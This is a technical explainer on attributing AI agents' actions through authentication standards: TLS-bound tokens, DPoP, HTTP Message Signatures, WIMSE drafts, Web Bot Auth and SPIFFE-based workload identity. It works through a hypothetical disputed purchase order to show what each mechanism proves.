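### Tokens bound to one TLS session

Krishnan and colleagues presented their draft to the IETF's OAuth group in May 2026 and asked whether the group might adopt it. A participant named Justin replied that it was "very reminiscent of tls token binding" and asked whether it avoided that standard's problems.

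The June version of the draft does avoid some of them. It needs no new TLS extension, because it uses the exporter, a function already built into TLS that lets both ends derive an extra secret value from their handshake. Each connection has a different value:

*E* = TLS-Exporter("EXPORTER-oauth-tls-session-bound", "", 32)

where 32 is the length in bytes. When A1 first uses a token on a connection, it creates a proof:

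proof = Sign(A1's private key, {SHA-256(token), *E*, time})

A1 sends the proof with the token. The order service checks the signature against the certificate on the connection, compares *E* with the value it derived itself, and checks the token's hash and the time. A1 can reuse the proof for every later request with the same token on that connection, so it doesn't have to sign each one.

Krishnan and colleagues object that RFC 8705 ties the token to a certificate and not to a connection. They write that "the token remains replayable" if a client uses the same certificate on several connections, or if a thief gets both the certificate and the token. But the thief can replay the token only with the private key too, since nobody can complete the handshake with the certificate alone. A thief who has the key can also open a new connection, derive a new *E* and sign a new proof. Krishnan and colleagues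 concede this as a residual risk, and suggest keeping the key in hardware and using short-lived certificates.

The name "session-bound" is slightly misleading. The token contains the certificate's hash and the label for deriving *E*, but not *E* itself, so whoever holds the key can use the token on any number of connections. The draft ties only the proof to a single connection. This adds little to RFC 8705's protection against a thief who has only the token. It might help against a thief with a copied TLS ticket, because a resumed TLS 1.3 connection has a new *E* and would need a new signature. Krishnan and colleagues noted in the April version of the draft that TLS 1.2 is less safe in this respect, because a resumed connection may reuse the old secret.

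The supplier can keep the proof, which is the more interesting gain for attribution. It could not have made the proof itself, since it lacks A1's private key, so it would have lasting evidence that a holder of the key had presented this token, along with the time the client gave. An outsider could not easily confirm which connection the proof belongs to, because only the two ends can compute *E*. Krishnan and colleagues face the same limit when one agent passes work to another, because the authorization server cannot check a proof from a connection it was not part of.

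The basic proof contains nothing about the order. Optional fields can add the request's method and address and a unique identifier, but A1 then has to sign every request, and the signature still does not cover the number of laptops. Covering that number requires a signature over the contents of the request.

The draft also does not work when a remote proxy ends the TLS connection, which was one of Token Binding's difficulties. It excludes this case because the order service would have to trust the proxy to report *E* correctly. The draft reports one implementation, whose source code is not public. In testing, the implementation rejected proofs captured on one connection and replayed on another. Individuals at JPMorgan Chase, Oracle, Telefónica and Aryaka wrote the draft, which is not an IETF standard.

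### The 02:13 order under mutual TLS

Suppose the order service had required certificate-bound tokens and logged the details of the connection:

```
02:13  POST /orders  quantity=400  client_id=purchasing-agent
       token_id=7f3c91  cert_hash=Qm7x…  resumed=no
```

The company's records show that A1 held the certificate with this hash. If the order service terminated the TLS connection itself and its log is accurate, someone who could use A1's private key opened the connection that carried the order. A token leaked from a log or a malicious tool server would not have been enough to place the order. A2 is also ruled out if it had its own key and could not use A1's key or connection.

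S is harder to rule out. If it runs inside A1's process, it can probably use A1's key. If it runs separately, it may still have sent the order through A1's sidecar or a connection A1 had already opened.

If a load balancer supplied the `cert_hash` value, investigators must establish that the load balancer checked the handshake and that nobody could have bypassed it. If the log entry contains `resumed=yes`, they must find the original handshake and ask who could have copied the session ticket since then.

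The evidence for the quantity is the weakest, because A1's signature covers only the handshake. If the company's records list an order from A1 for 4 laptops and the supplier's log lists 400, an outsider cannot tell from the TLS connection which is right.

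## Signed requests with DPoP, HTTP Message Signatures and workload proof tokens

With mutual TLS, the agent's key signs only the handshake that opens a connection. An agent can instead sign a statement about each request and send it in a header, one of the labelled fields that come before the body of a web request. The signature then passes through a load balancer with the rest of the request, and the order service can check it even if it took no part in the TLS handshake. How much the signature proves about the 02:13 order depends on which parts of the request A1 signed.

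### How DPoP ties a token to a key

Fett, Campbell and colleagues (2023), in *OAuth 2.0 Demonstrating Proof of Possession (DPoP)*, designed DPoP for cases where mutual TLS is unavailable or inconvenient, such as applications that run in a web browser. MCP's pending proposal would use it for agents. For the purchasing agent it works like this:

1. A1 generates a key pair and keeps the private key.
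2. A1 requests a token from the authorization server and attaches a DPoP proof, a small JWT that contains A1's public key and that A1 has signed.
3. The authorization server checks the proof, computes a SHA-256 hash of the public key (its thumbprint) and puts the thumbprint in the token as `"cnf": {"jkt": "0kVr…"}`. Its reply gives the token type as `DPoP`. If the type is `Bearer`, the token works without a proof.
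4. A1 signs a new proof for every request to the order service and sends it along with the token.
5. The order service checks the proof and compares the key in it with the thumbprint in the token.

A1 chooses its own key, and no certificate authority vouches for it, so an investigator relies on the authorization server's record to connect a logged thumbprint to A1. That record may be weaker evidence than it looks, because, as Fett and colleagues point out, only the shared TLS connection links a client's login to its DPoP proof, and someone could have copied either one from elsewhere.

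Refresh tokens can make it even harder to tell which copy acted. The authorization server ties a refresh token to the DPoP key only if the client has no credentials of its own. If every copy of the purchasing agent logs in with the same client secret, A2 could take A1's refresh token and exchange it for an access token that works with A2's key. An investigator who traced that access token back to the original login would identify A1 instead of A2.

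### A proof for the 02:13 order

Suppose that A1 wants 4 laptops and sends this request:

```
POST /orders?delivery=express HTTP/1.1
Host: orders.supplier.example
Authorization: DPoP (the access token)
DPoP: (the proof)
Content-Type: application/json

{"item":"laptop","quantity":4}
```

After decoding, the proof has a header and a set of claims, here with the long values shortened:

```
{ "typ": "dpop+jwt",
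  "alg": "ES256",
  "jwk": {"kty": "EC", "crv": "P-256", "x": "mB4t…", "y": "Jw9c…"} }

{ "jti": "Rk2vT81qLw",
  "htm": "POST",
  "htu": "https://orders.supplier.example/orders",
  "iat": 1796177585,
  "ath": "pL8w…",
  "nonce": "u5Tz…" }
```

A1 signs both parts together with its private key.

| Field | Meaning |
|---|---|
| `typ` | This JWT is a DPoP proof |
| `alg` | The signature algorithm |
| `jwk` | A1's public key |
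| `jti` | A random identifier for this proof, separate from the token's own `jti` |
| `htm` | The request's method, here `POST` |
| `htu` | The address, without the query string |
| `iat` | When A1 made the proof, in seconds since 1970 (here 02:13:05) |
| `ath` | A SHA-256 hash of the access token |
| `nonce` | A value that the order service supplied, if it uses this option |

The order service must then make twelve checks, which Fett and colleagues allow in any order:

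1. The request has only one `DPoP` header.
2. The header contains a single, well-formed JWT.
3. All the required fields are present.
4. `typ` is `dpop+jwt`, so nobody can pass off something A1 signed for another purpose.
5. `alg` names a public-key signature algorithm that the service accepts.
6. The signature is valid for the public key in `jwk`.
7. `jwk` does not contain a private key.
8. `htm` matches the method of the request.
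9. `htu` matches the address, ignoring any query string.
10. `nonce` matches the value the service supplied, if it supplied one.
11. The proof is recent enough.
12. `ath` matches the token's hash, and the key in `jwk` matches the thumbprint in the token.

A thief who had only A1's token could pass the first eleven checks with a new key, because the proof includes its own public key. The thumbprint comparison in check 12 stops the thief.

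As with certificate-bound tokens, a service that ignores the `cnf` field accepts the token without proof of possession. A thumbprint in a logged token doesn't show that the service checked a proof, so the log has to record the check itself.

### What DPoP leaves unsigned

The claims cover the method and the address up to the question mark, but not `?delivery=express`, the `Content-Type` header or the body, which includes the quantity. The proof ties A1's key to "POST /orders" with a particular token, so it would still be valid if the quantity changed from 4 laptops to 400.

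Fett and colleagues deliberately kept the signed part small because software along the route can rewrite a web request in many harmless ways, which makes it hard for the sender and receiver to agree on exactly what to sign. They rely on TLS to protect the rest. The standard allows extra claims, so the company and the supplier could agree to add a hash of the body, but services outside that agreement would not check it.

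How much this matters depends on how the service uses its addresses. For `DELETE /orders/8841`, the method and address describe practically the whole action. MCP servers, by contrast, typically offer all their tools at a single address, and the request body names the tool. A DPoP proof for such a request would show that A1 called the server, but not whether it asked for a price list or placed an order.

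### HTTP Message Signatures and the changed quantity

*HTTP Message Signatures* (RFC 9421), by Backman, Richer and Sporny, leaves the signer and the application to decide which parts of a request to sign. It provides no way to sign the body directly, so A1 hashes the body, puts the hash in the `Content-Digest` header that *Digest Fields* (Polli and Pardue, 2024) defines for this purpose, and signs that header.

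For the order of 4 laptops, A1 could sign this text:

```
"@method": POST
"@authority": orders.supplier.example
"@path": /orders
"@query": ?delivery=express
"content-type": application/json
"content-digest": sha-256=:4Hn9…:
"@signature-params": ("@method" "@authority" "@path" "@query"
    "content-type" "content-digest");created=1796177585;keyid="a1"
```

The last entry lists the covered parts, the time and the key. A1 sends that list in a `Signature-Input` header and the signature *s* in a `Signature` header. The order service rebuilds the text from the request it received and checks two things:

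SHA-256(body received) = the value in `Content-Digest`

Verify(A1's public key, rebuilt text, *s*)

Now suppose that a gateway decrypts the request on its way to the order service and changes something before passing it on.

| What the gateway changes | DPoP proof | HTTP signature with a content digest |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Passes | Passes |
| The quantity, from 4 to 400 | Passes | Fails, because the new body's hash is `zT1c…` and the header contains `4Hn9…` |
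| The quantity and the `Content-Digest` header | Passes | Fails, because A1 signed the old digest |
| `delivery=express` to `delivery=standard` | Passes | Fails, because A1 signed the query string |
| The path, from `/orders` to `/returns` | Fails | Fails |

The service has to make both checks. If it verifies the signature but doesn't hash the body, it will accept the 400 laptops. The same happens if A1 leaves `content-digest` out of the list. An investigator who finds "signature valid" in a log therefore also needs to see the list.

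A failed check doesn't prove tampering, though. Backman and colleagues define a standard form for the signed text so that the signature survives routine changes, such as reordered headers or a conversion between versions of HTTP. But the digest changes if a gateway merely removes the spaces from an order, even though the order still means the same thing.

Proxies may also have good reason to change a part of the request that A1 signed. In an example in the IETF standard, a reverse proxy replaces the public host name with an internal one and adds its own signature alongside the client's. The client's signature covers the old name, so it no longer matches the request that arrives. The service can either restore the old name from its configuration or trust that the proxy checked the signature before changing anything. Trusting the proxy brings back the difficulty that mutual TLS has with load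 balancers. The improvement over mutual TLS is that an investigator can check A1's signature later if the supplier keeps it and knows the original host name.

### Proof tokens and signatures in WIMSE

The IETF's WIMSE group has drafts for both approaches. Both use a Workload Identity Token, which contains a workload's name and public key. Services must not accept this token as a bearer token, so the workload must also send a proof. The drafts differ in what that proof covers.

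*WIMSE Workload Proof Token* (Campbell and Schwenkschuster, 2026) follows the pattern of DPoP. A1 signs a short-lived JWT containing the request's address, an expiry time, a random identifier and a hash of A1's identity token. If the request also includes a token that describes the user or the wider transaction, the proof must contain a hash of that token too, so nobody can swap in another user's token without invalidating the proof.

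A workload proof token contains neither the request's method nor its body. A DPoP proof does include the method, so a proof made for `GET /orders`, which would list existing orders, cannot be used for `POST /orders`, which places one. A malicious gateway that received a workload proof token with the `GET` request could attach it to the `POST` request, as long as the order service had not already recorded the token's identifier. Campbell and Schwenkschuster accept that their design does not protect against an actively malicious intermediary.

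The alternative is a stricter version of HTTP Message Signatures. *WIMSE Workload-to-Workload Authentication with HTTP Signatures* (Salowey and Sheffer, 2026) requires the sender to sign the method, path, query string and identity token, and to include a content digest whenever there is a body. The recipient must compare the digest with the body it received, so it would detect the changed quantity. The signature omits the host name because load balancers often rewrite it, and the sender instead signs a separate value that names the intended recipient. Headers outside the required list can still change unnoticed.

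A1 can also demand a signed response. The order service would then sign its status code, a digest of its reply and the random value from A1's request. This would give the company its own evidence, so if the supplier had confirmed 4 laptops, it could not later claim to have confirmed 400.

Neither draft guarantees that only one instance has the key. Campbell and Schwenkschuster require a separate private key for each workload name, but only recommend a separate one for each token. If A1 and A2 run under the same name, they could share a key and still comply.

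In June 2025, the design team for the IETF's *WIMSE Workload to Workload* (2025) expected to pick one of the two approaches. The group has since continued with both, publishing new drafts of the proof token in August 2026 and of the signature profile in October. Salowey and Sheffer see some reason to keep both, because proof tokens are easier to adapt to systems that don't use HTTP, such as message queues, while signatures protect better against changes in transit. Neither draft is a standard yet.

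### Web Bot Auth

The order service example assumes a company known in advance, but many agents visit websites where they have no account. These sites usually have to recognise them by network address or by a label that anyone can copy. Web Bot Auth is an IETF effort to let these agents sign their requests instead.

*HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* (Meunier and Major, 2026) describes how an agent can sign its requests to websites. The agent's provider publishes its public keys at a web address. The agent puts that address in a `Signature-Agent` header and signs the header along with at least the name of the site it is visiting. The site fetches the keys and checks the signature. It can then use the provider's address to log, limit or block requests, much as it would use a network address.

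A valid signature shows that someone with one of the published keys signed the covered parts of the request. Meunier and Major write that it does not establish who operates the agent or whether the request was authorized. If the vendor of the purchasing agent signed for all its customers under one address, a website could not use that address to tell the company from another customer, much less A1 from A2. The signature also identifies the key, which would help tell instances apart if each had its own. The draft recommends a separate key pair for each automated client.

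The minimum signature binds very little of the request. If it covers only the site's name and the `Signature-Agent` header, it is valid for any method, path and body at that site until it expires. The recommended limit is 24 hours, so someone who observed a harmless page visit at 09:00 could attach the same signature to an order at 02:13 the next morning. Agents can also cover the method, the path and a content digest, but the draft does not require this, on the grounds that most automated traffic only fetches pages and a digest would force agents to hold a whole body in memory before sending it. That seems reasonable for a search crawler but much less so for an agent that buys things.

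Work on the standard is behind schedule. According to the explainer *web-bot-auth*, the working group was due to submit its technical specifications for approval by 30 April 2026. The document history of the IETF's *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* (2026) shows that the group adopted the draft only on 1 September. The IETF (2026) scheduled 40 minutes of its July session for this draft and another 40 for a proposal to authenticate bots anonymously, which would presumably help little with attribution.

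*web-bot-auth* reports that Cloudflare, which handles traffic for many websites, already verifies these signatures in its firewall and bot-management products. Cloudflare recommends that signatures expire after about a minute, which is far stricter than the draft. However, it does not check nonces, so it would not use them to detect a signature being reused within that minute.

### Replay within the accepted window

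Anyone who obtains a proof and its token, for example from a gateway or a log, can try to send them again. A DPoP proof works only for the same method and address, but it doesn't cover the body, so an attacker can reuse the proof from an order for 4 laptops to order 400. If the signature covers the content digest, the attacker can only repeat the original order for 4.

The order service limits replay by rejecting old proofs. It may also have to accept proofs dated slightly in the future, because A1's clock could be fast. If it accepts proofs up to *p* seconds old and up to *f* seconds ahead of its own clock, a proof can remain usable for

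*p* + *f* seconds

With 60 seconds each way, that is two minutes.

To stop replay within this time, the service can store the identifier of each proof until the proof is too old to be accepted. At 1,000 requests a second and a two-minute window, that is 120,000 identifiers. Stored as 32-byte hashes, they take up just under 4 megabytes, plus some overhead.

Memory is therefore a minor obstacle. Coordinating servers is harder, because a large service runs on many of them and an attacker can send copies of a request to two at the same moment. To reject one copy, the servers need a shared record where they can look up and store an identifier in a single step. This delays every request and adds a component that can fail. Fett and colleagues concede that it is not always feasible. Salowey and Sheffer don't require servers to share their records, and accept that a replay to a different server may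 succeed. Meunier and Major add that if the record is unavailable, a service should not treat a valid signature as evidence that it detected or prevented replay.

The identifiers are useful to investigators even if the service does not enforce them. If the log shows two orders with the same `jti`, A1's key signed only once and someone sent the proof twice. If the identifiers differ, the key signed twice, but the agent may have decided only once, because DPoP clients should make a new proof even when they retry a request after a network error.

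### Proofs made in advance

A1 writes the time in `iat` itself, so the signature proves that A1's key signed that time but not that the time is correct. Someone who briefly controlled A1 at 01:45 could have it sign a proof dated 02:13:05, copy the proof and the token to another machine, and place the order from there at 02:13 without further access to A1 or its key. Fett and colleagues give the example of a bank employee who makes proofs on a bank computer and later uses them on another machine, out of reach of the bank's audit controls.

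Because the proof includes a hash of the token, an attacker can't prepare proofs for a token that doesn't exist yet, and any prepared for the current token stop working when it expires. The token in the example was valid from 01:40 to 02:40, which still gives an attacker plenty of time.

A nonce from the order service solves this problem. When A1 sends a request without one, the service rejects it and returns an unpredictable value in a `DPoP-Nonce` header. A1 puts this value in a new proof and tries again. If the service issued the nonce at 02:12:50, the key must have signed the proof after that time. The service can also include its own time in the nonce and rely on that instead of `iat`, so the two clocks don't have to agree. It can send the next nonce with each successful response, so that A1 doesn't have to make every request twice.

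The nonces in the WIMSE signature profile help a service recognise a repeated request, but they don't stop an attacker from preparing signed requests in advance, because the sender chooses the nonce as well as the date. In HTTP Message Signatures generally, a service can use the `Accept-Signature` header to ask for a nonce that it chooses itself.

### Relay through an intermediary

Signed requests are effective against one kind of relay. If a malicious tool server receives a token and proof from A1 and forwards them to the order service, the order service refuses the request because the proof's `htu` contains the tool server's address. It would have accepted a bearer token without an audience restriction.

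Fresh nonces help much less if the attacker can run code inside A1's process. The attacker can then forward each nonce to A1, have A1's key sign it, and send the resulting proof from any machine. According to Fett and colleagues, this works as long as the client is online, even if nobody can extract the key. The signature still narrows the suspects from everyone who had the token to everyone who could get A1's key to sign.

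### What signing costs

An ordinary server processor can make or check thousands of elliptic-curve signatures a second, so each one takes very little time compared with the time the language model takes to choose what to order. The extra computation is more noticeable for a service that handles heavy traffic from many agents.

Signatures also make requests larger. The sample DPoP proof in Fett and colleagues adds 524 characters to a request that already carries the token. Newer versions of HTTP can avoid resending a header that stays the same throughout a connection, but not a signature that changes with every request. Meunier and Major warn against saving these bytes by reusing one signature, since anyone who copies it can use it until it expires.

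A service could instead check one signature and then issue a session credential for later requests, which saves work on both sides. But unless the session credential requires its own proof, it is a bearer token, and the log entries for those later requests are no better evidence than other entries based on bearer tokens.

### Why an archived signature can convince a third party

With an HTTP signature, only A1's side has the private key. The supplier can check the signature but can't create one, so a valid signature over the digest of an order for 400 laptops shows that the supplier did not invent the order. An arbitrator who trusts neither company can run the same check years later. A recorded TLS connection can't prove what the company ordered, because both ends share the session keys.

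To allow this, the supplier has to keep:

- the body of the order, byte for byte
- every other part that A1 signed, in its original form, including the host name if a proxy replaced it
- the `Signature-Input` and `Signature` headers
- A1's public key, with evidence that it belonged to the company's agent

If the supplier's system reads the order into a database and discards the original text, nobody may be able to reproduce the hash. The remaining records would show that A1's key signed an order, but not the quantity ordered. A DPoP proof is easy to archive because it contains its own public key and all the signed claims, but those claims never included the quantity.

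The access token can serve as the evidence about the key if A1 uses the key bound to that token for its HTTP signature. The company's own authorization server signed the token, a JWT that contains the key's thumbprint, so the company could hardly deny having issued a token for that key. This does not work if the token is a random string that the service has to look up. Proving that a key is the company's is also harder with Web Bot Auth, where the site learns which keys belong to an address by fetching them over TLS. A dishonest site could generate a key pair, sign an order with it and claim to have found the public key at the company's address. An independent record of the keys published there would show whether the claim was true.

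The signature must also be a digital signature, made with a private key that only the signer holds. Backman and colleagues also allow a check value that either side can compute from a shared secret. This protects an order from tampering by outsiders, but the supplier could have produced the value itself. Meunier and Major forbid shared secrets in Web Bot Auth for that reason.

Keeping this evidence can conflict with the rules for handling it safely. Campbell and Schwenkschuster prohibit software from logging complete workload proof tokens by default, because someone who reads the log could replay a token that has not yet expired. Software could write only the proof's identifier and hash to the ordinary log, then move the complete proof to a restricted archive once it has expired. An expired proof can't be used to place an order, but anyone with the public key can still verify it.

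## Workload identity and what a SPIFFE name refers to

An investigator who has a valid signature on the 02:13 order still has to connect the signing key to an agent. The investigator can do this from the company's records only if the system that issued the key had identified the program that requested it. Workload identity systems issue names and keys to running software.

### The problem of the first secret

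Suppose the company moves the API keys from the purchasing agent's configuration to a central vault. A1 must now prove to the vault that it is the purchasing agent. If it does this with a password, the company has to store that password somewhere A1 can read it, and a second vault would only repeat the problem. If the company puts the password in the disk image, every copy of the agent has it, and so does anyone who copies the image.

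The way out is for the platform to recognise the software, so that the software doesn't have to present a secret. The operating system already knows which program is running under which user account, and the cloud provider knows which machines it has started. SPIFFE (Secure Production Identity Framework for Everyone) is an open standard for names and credentials based on this kind of knowledge. A name, or SPIFFE ID, looks like a web address:

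`spiffe://company.example/purchasing-agent`

The part after the two slashes is the trust domain, a group of systems whose credentials can all be checked against the same root keys. The credential that proves the name is an SVID (SPIFFE Verifiable Identity Document). According to SPIFFE, a program can request an SVID without knowing its own name or holding any token, so nobody has to ship a secret with the program.

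### How SPIRE recognises a process

SPIRE is the main implementation of SPIFFE. A central server signs the credentials for a trust domain, and a helper program runs on every machine. The helper's official name is the SPIRE Agent, though it has nothing to do with AI. An administrator first tells the server how to recognise each workload. According to SPIFFE's *Registering workloads*, a registration entry contains a SPIFFE ID, a parent ID and one or more selectors, which are properties that the process must have. An entry for the purchasing agent might look like this:

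```
SPIFFE ID:  spiffe://company.example/purchasing-agent
Parent ID:  spiffe://company.example/machine-7
Selectors:  unix:uid:1001
            unix:path:/opt/purchasing/agent
```

SPIFFE's *SPIRE Concepts* describes what happens next. If machine 7 is rented from Amazon Web Services (AWS), the steps are:

1. The helper starts on machine 7 and sends the server an identity document that it got from AWS. The server asks AWS to confirm the document and issues the helper its own SVID.
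2. The server sends the helper the registration entries for workloads that may run on that machine.
3. The helper requests a certificate for each of these workloads, and the server signs it. The helper keeps the results in a cache.
4. A1 starts and asks the helper for an SVID over a local connection, without a password.
5. The helper asks the operating system which process is calling and looks up its properties, such as its user account and file path.
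6. The properties match the entry, so the helper gives A1 the cached certificate and its private key.

Some machines may still need a first secret. If no cloud provider can vouch for a machine, the administrator may give the helper a join token, a password that works only once. The helper also needs a certificate in advance so that it can recognise the real server. But this setup is done for each machine, not each process, and a company has far fewer machines than processes. The purchasing agent itself starts with no secret that could be stolen.

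A1's SVID shows that a helper on a recognised machine found a process with the registered properties. In the entry above, those properties are a user account and a file path, so a modified program at the same path would also match. Hardware evidence can strengthen the check on the machine. SPIFFE also assumes that one workload cannot steal another's credentials once issued, which the operator must ensure.

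If A1 starts S from the same program under the same user account, S also matches the entry. S can then ask the helper for an SVID and receive one in the name of `purchasing-agent`, even if A1 has passed nothing on to it.

### X.509-SVIDs, JWT-SVIDs and WIT-SVIDs

The steps above produce an X.509-SVID, which is a certificate. SPIFFE also defines two kinds of token.

| | X.509-SVID | JWT-SVID | WIT-SVID |
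|---|---|---|---|
| Form | Certificate | Token | Token |
| Contains the workload's public key | Yes | No | Yes |
| How the workload uses it | In a mutual TLS handshake | In the ordinary bearer header | With a signed proof for each request |
| What the key signs | The handshake | Nothing | Depends on the type of proof |
| Typical lifetime | Minutes to hours | Seconds to a few minutes | Minutes to hours |

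Anyone who has a copy of a JWT-SVID can use it. SPIFFE's *JWT-SVID* specification requires every token to name its audience and strongly recommends naming only one. If A1's token named both the order service and a shipping service, the shipping service could send the token to the order service and appear to be the purchasing agent. SPIFFE advises using certificates whenever possible, but accepts that a token may be the only option when there is a load balancer between the two workloads.

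The WIT-SVID is SPIFFE's version of the Workload Identity Token from the IETF's WIMSE group, and is still at the "incubating" stage. Like that token, it works only with proof of possession. The *WIT-SVID* specification forbids workloads to send the token in the header used for bearer tokens, so that a service expecting a bearer token doesn't accept it by mistake.

A WIT-SVID can also contain a `jti`, which an investigator can match with the issuer's records, as with an access token's `jti`. But an issuer may give the same token, or different tokens with the same key, to several instances of a workload on one machine. SPIFFE warns implementers to consider how this sharing affects auditing and revocation.

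### Why A1 and A2 share a name

SPIFFE defines a workload as a piece of software deployed with a particular configuration for a single purpose, and a workload "may comprise multiple running instances". Two copies of the purchasing agent fit that description, so the standard allows them to share a name.

They usually do in Kubernetes, a system for running software in containers across many machines. *Agent Identity and Access Management*, a blog post from the software company Solo.io, explains how this works with Istio, a common tool for securing traffic between programs. Istio takes the SPIFFE name from the program's Kubernetes service account. An administrator who wants four copies of a trading agent writes `replicas: 4` in its configuration. All four copies run under one service account and therefore get one name:

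`spiffe://acme-bank.com/ns/trading/sa/trading-agent-sa`

This kind of name identifies a deployment. If the order service logs only `spiffe://company.example/purchasing-agent`, the investigator has much stronger evidence than before that the order came from the company's installation, but still can't tell whether it came from A1 or A2.

SPIFFE allows finer names, down to individual processes, so this is the operator's choice, not a limit of the standard. The operator can separate the copies in two ways.

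One is to give each instance its own key, and therefore its own certificate, under the shared name. The order service would have to log the certificate's hash or serial number:

```
02:13  POST /orders  quantity=400
       spiffe_id=spiffe://company.example/purchasing-agent
       cert_serial=5c19e0…
```

After certificate `5c19e0…` expires, the company has to keep its record of who held it for as long as an investigation might take to begin. If certificates last an hour, A1 alone adds at least 24 entries a day.

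SPIRE does not automatically issue separate keys. The helper answers requests from a cache, and code documentation on pkg.go.dev for a fork of SPIRE describes that cache as holding signed certificates for each registration entry, not for each process. A1 and A2 therefore seem likely to get the same certificate and key if they run on one machine.

The other way is to put the instance in the name. The Solo.io post proposes adding a path such as `/instance/001` to the end of the SPIFFE ID. Services that already log names would then record the instance without logging anything else. However, SPIRE can assign different names only to processes it can tell apart, so A1 and A2 would need to differ in some property, such as the user account each runs under.

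| What the order service logs | A1 and A2 on different machines | A1 and A2 on one machine |
|---|---|---|
| The shared name only | Cannot separate them | Cannot separate them |
| The shared name and the certificate's serial number | Separates them, if the company kept its issuance records | Does not separate them if SPIRE gave both the same certificate |
| A name with an instance path | Separates them | Separates them, if SPIRE can tell the processes apart |

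In every row, S can still appear as A1 if SPIRE gives it A1's credential.

Names for individual instances make it harder to write access rules, because the administrator can't list names that don't exist yet. A later Solo.io post, *What 'is' Agent Identity?*, suggests writing the rules for the class of agent and using the instance's identity to attribute actions. The order service might accept any name that begins with `spiffe://company.example/purchasing-agent/` and log the full name. An instance could have fewer permissions than its class but never more. This division seems sensible and is close to McGuinness's proposal to keep one `client_id` for an application and add an instance identifier.

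### Google Cloud's Agent Identity

Agent Identity from Google Cloud is a working example of SPIFFE names for AI agents. When a company deploys an agent, Google assigns it a name based on the resource that hosts it. For the purchasing agent, the name would have roughly this form:

```
spiffe://(organisation's trust domain)/resources/aiplatform/
    projects/(project number)/locations/(region)/
    reasoningEngines/(resource ID of the purchasing agent)
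```

The name identifies the organisation, project, region and hosted agent, but not the running copy. If Google runs two copies of the purchasing agent to handle load, both would presumably have this name. The documentation says each agent gets a certificate, but doesn't say whether parallel copies get separate ones.

The certificate is valid for 24 hours and Google renews it automatically. To use one of Google's own services, the agent requests an access token that works only with its certificate. Google contrasts this with its older service accounts, which several workloads may share and for which developers can create long-lived keys.

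A company can also route its agents' traffic through Google's Agent Gateway, which checks what each agent may access. The agent connects to the gateway over mutual TLS, but the connection ends there, so Google uses DPoP for the rest of the way. Google Cloud's *Context-Aware Access agent security* describes the sequence:

1. When Google first assigns the agent an identity, it creates a key pair for it and makes a DPoP proof, which it encrypts and places in the agent's token.
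2. The agent connects to the gateway with its certificate and token.
3. The gateway checks the agent's permissions and has a second DPoP proof generated for the service that the agent wants to use.
4. Google checks that the same private key made both proofs, and then lets the request through.

In ordinary DPoP the client signs its own proofs, but here the platform manages the key and the gateway supplies the proof. The proof is good evidence that Google's gateway handled a request from something with the agent's certificate, but it does not show that A1's process signed the request. An investigator therefore relies on the gateway's logs, much as with any other proxy.

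A company that wants agents to share tokens can switch off enforcement of the binding with a single setting, so an investigator should check that setting before relying on a token. Google Cloud's *Authenticate your AI agents* describes unbound tokens as the default for calls between agents on Cloud Run, Google's service for running containers, although Google's Python libraries request bound tokens when certificates are available.

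If the company deletes the purchasing agent and redeploys it with the same code, settings and display name, the replacement gets a new resource ID and therefore a new identity and SPIFFE name. The old permissions do not carry over. This helps an investigator, because nobody can mistake the new agent's actions for the old one's. But a search for the current name will miss the agent's earlier actions, so the company needs its own record of which names belonged to the same agent. On Cloud Run, the SPIFFE name ends in the service name, which the company chooses, so it is less clear that a replacement with the same service name would look different.

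The SPIFFE identity is much less useful outside Google, where the supplier's order service may accept only an API key or an OAuth token. Google stores such credentials in a vault called the auth manager. The agent proves its SPIFFE identity to the auth manager, gets the supplier's API key and sends it to the supplier. The supplier's log then contains the key's account but no SPIFFE name. Google's records might show that the purchasing agent retrieved the key at 02:12, and an investigator could match that entry to the supplier's by time. This evidence is circumstantial, because A2 could also have sent the order if it had retrieved the same key an hour earlier and kept it.

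User credentials are safer when a company uses Google's Agent Identity with both the gateway and Gemini Enterprise, Google's AI product for businesses. The auth manager encrypts the credential and only the gateway decrypts it, so the agent never has a usable copy to leak or pass on. The supplier still receives an ordinary credential, but the company can look for the order in the gateway's records.

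### Microsoft's and Amazon's agent identities

Microsoft says its equivalent, Entra Agent ID, is generally available. An administrator creates a template, called a blueprint, and then creates agent identities from it. The login credentials belong to the blueprint, and software uses them to request tokens for an individual agent identity. If the company created a purchasing agent and an invoicing agent from one blueprint, anyone with the blueprint's credentials could presumably get a token for either. The name in the log would then depend on which identity the caller had requested.

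Copies of an agent do not normally get their own identities in Entra. RebelAdmin, a practitioner's blog, advises one identity per logical agent and treats replicas of the same code as one agent scaled out, unless each instance needs its own lifecycle.

The activity logs for Microsoft Graph, the interface to much of a company's Microsoft data, record an agent's requests as those of an ordinary application. Microsoft explains that an investigator has to join them with the sign-in logs to find out that the application was an agent. Some agents also have a paired user account, which Microsoft offers for systems that accept only users, and requests from that account appear under a different identifier.

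Amazon's AgentCore, a service for running agents, also gives the agent a stable name. *What 'is' Agent Identity?* explains that the agent runs in a small virtual machine, which Amazon may replace after, for example, 900 seconds of inactivity. The name stays the same when the machine is replaced. Amazon calls it a "workload identity", but it refers to the agent, not the virtual machine. On 2 December 2026, KBY Technologies' *AWS IAM for Agents, Bedrock Gateway and Greenlight* reported that AWS had also previewed per-agent identities in its main permission system.

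All three companies thus name the agent that a customer has configured or deployed. It makes sense to assign permissions to that agent, because they should not change every time a copy restarts. However, an investigator cannot tell from the agent's name which copy to stop.

### The argument that agents are workloads

Kasselman and colleagues argue that AI agents don't need a new kind of identity. An agent is a running program, so it needs a name, a credential, a way to authenticate and a way to get permission. SPIFFE and WIMSE already provide names and credentials, mutual TLS and signed requests handle authentication, and OAuth handles permission. Their draft describes how to combine these standards and defines no new protocol. It says each agent must have exactly one identifier, which must stay the same for the lifetime of the workload identity so that permissions and audit records can depend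 on it.

Lombardo, a co-author of the draft, puts the argument more bluntly in *Assembly Required*: "we don't have a standards gap. We have an assembly gap." Lombardo thinks new proposals for agent identity kept reinventing token formats and other things that had worked for years. Lombardo accepts that agents carry different risks, since they choose their tools as they go, cross between organisations and may exist for only seconds. Lombardo also points out that OpenAI, Anthropic and Snowflake now let workloads log in to their platforms with short-lived credentials instead of static API keys.

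That is good evidence that the existing standards work for access. It is weaker evidence that they work for attribution, because a model provider can serve a customer without knowing which copy of the customer's agent is calling. The draft doesn't ensure that the copies can be told apart either, because it requires two identifiers only if the company regards A1 and A2 as two agents. If the company regards them as one, a single identifier is enough.

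The WIMSE group has adopted the work. By September 2026, a working-group draft had replaced the one by Kasselman and colleagues.

### Nondeterminism

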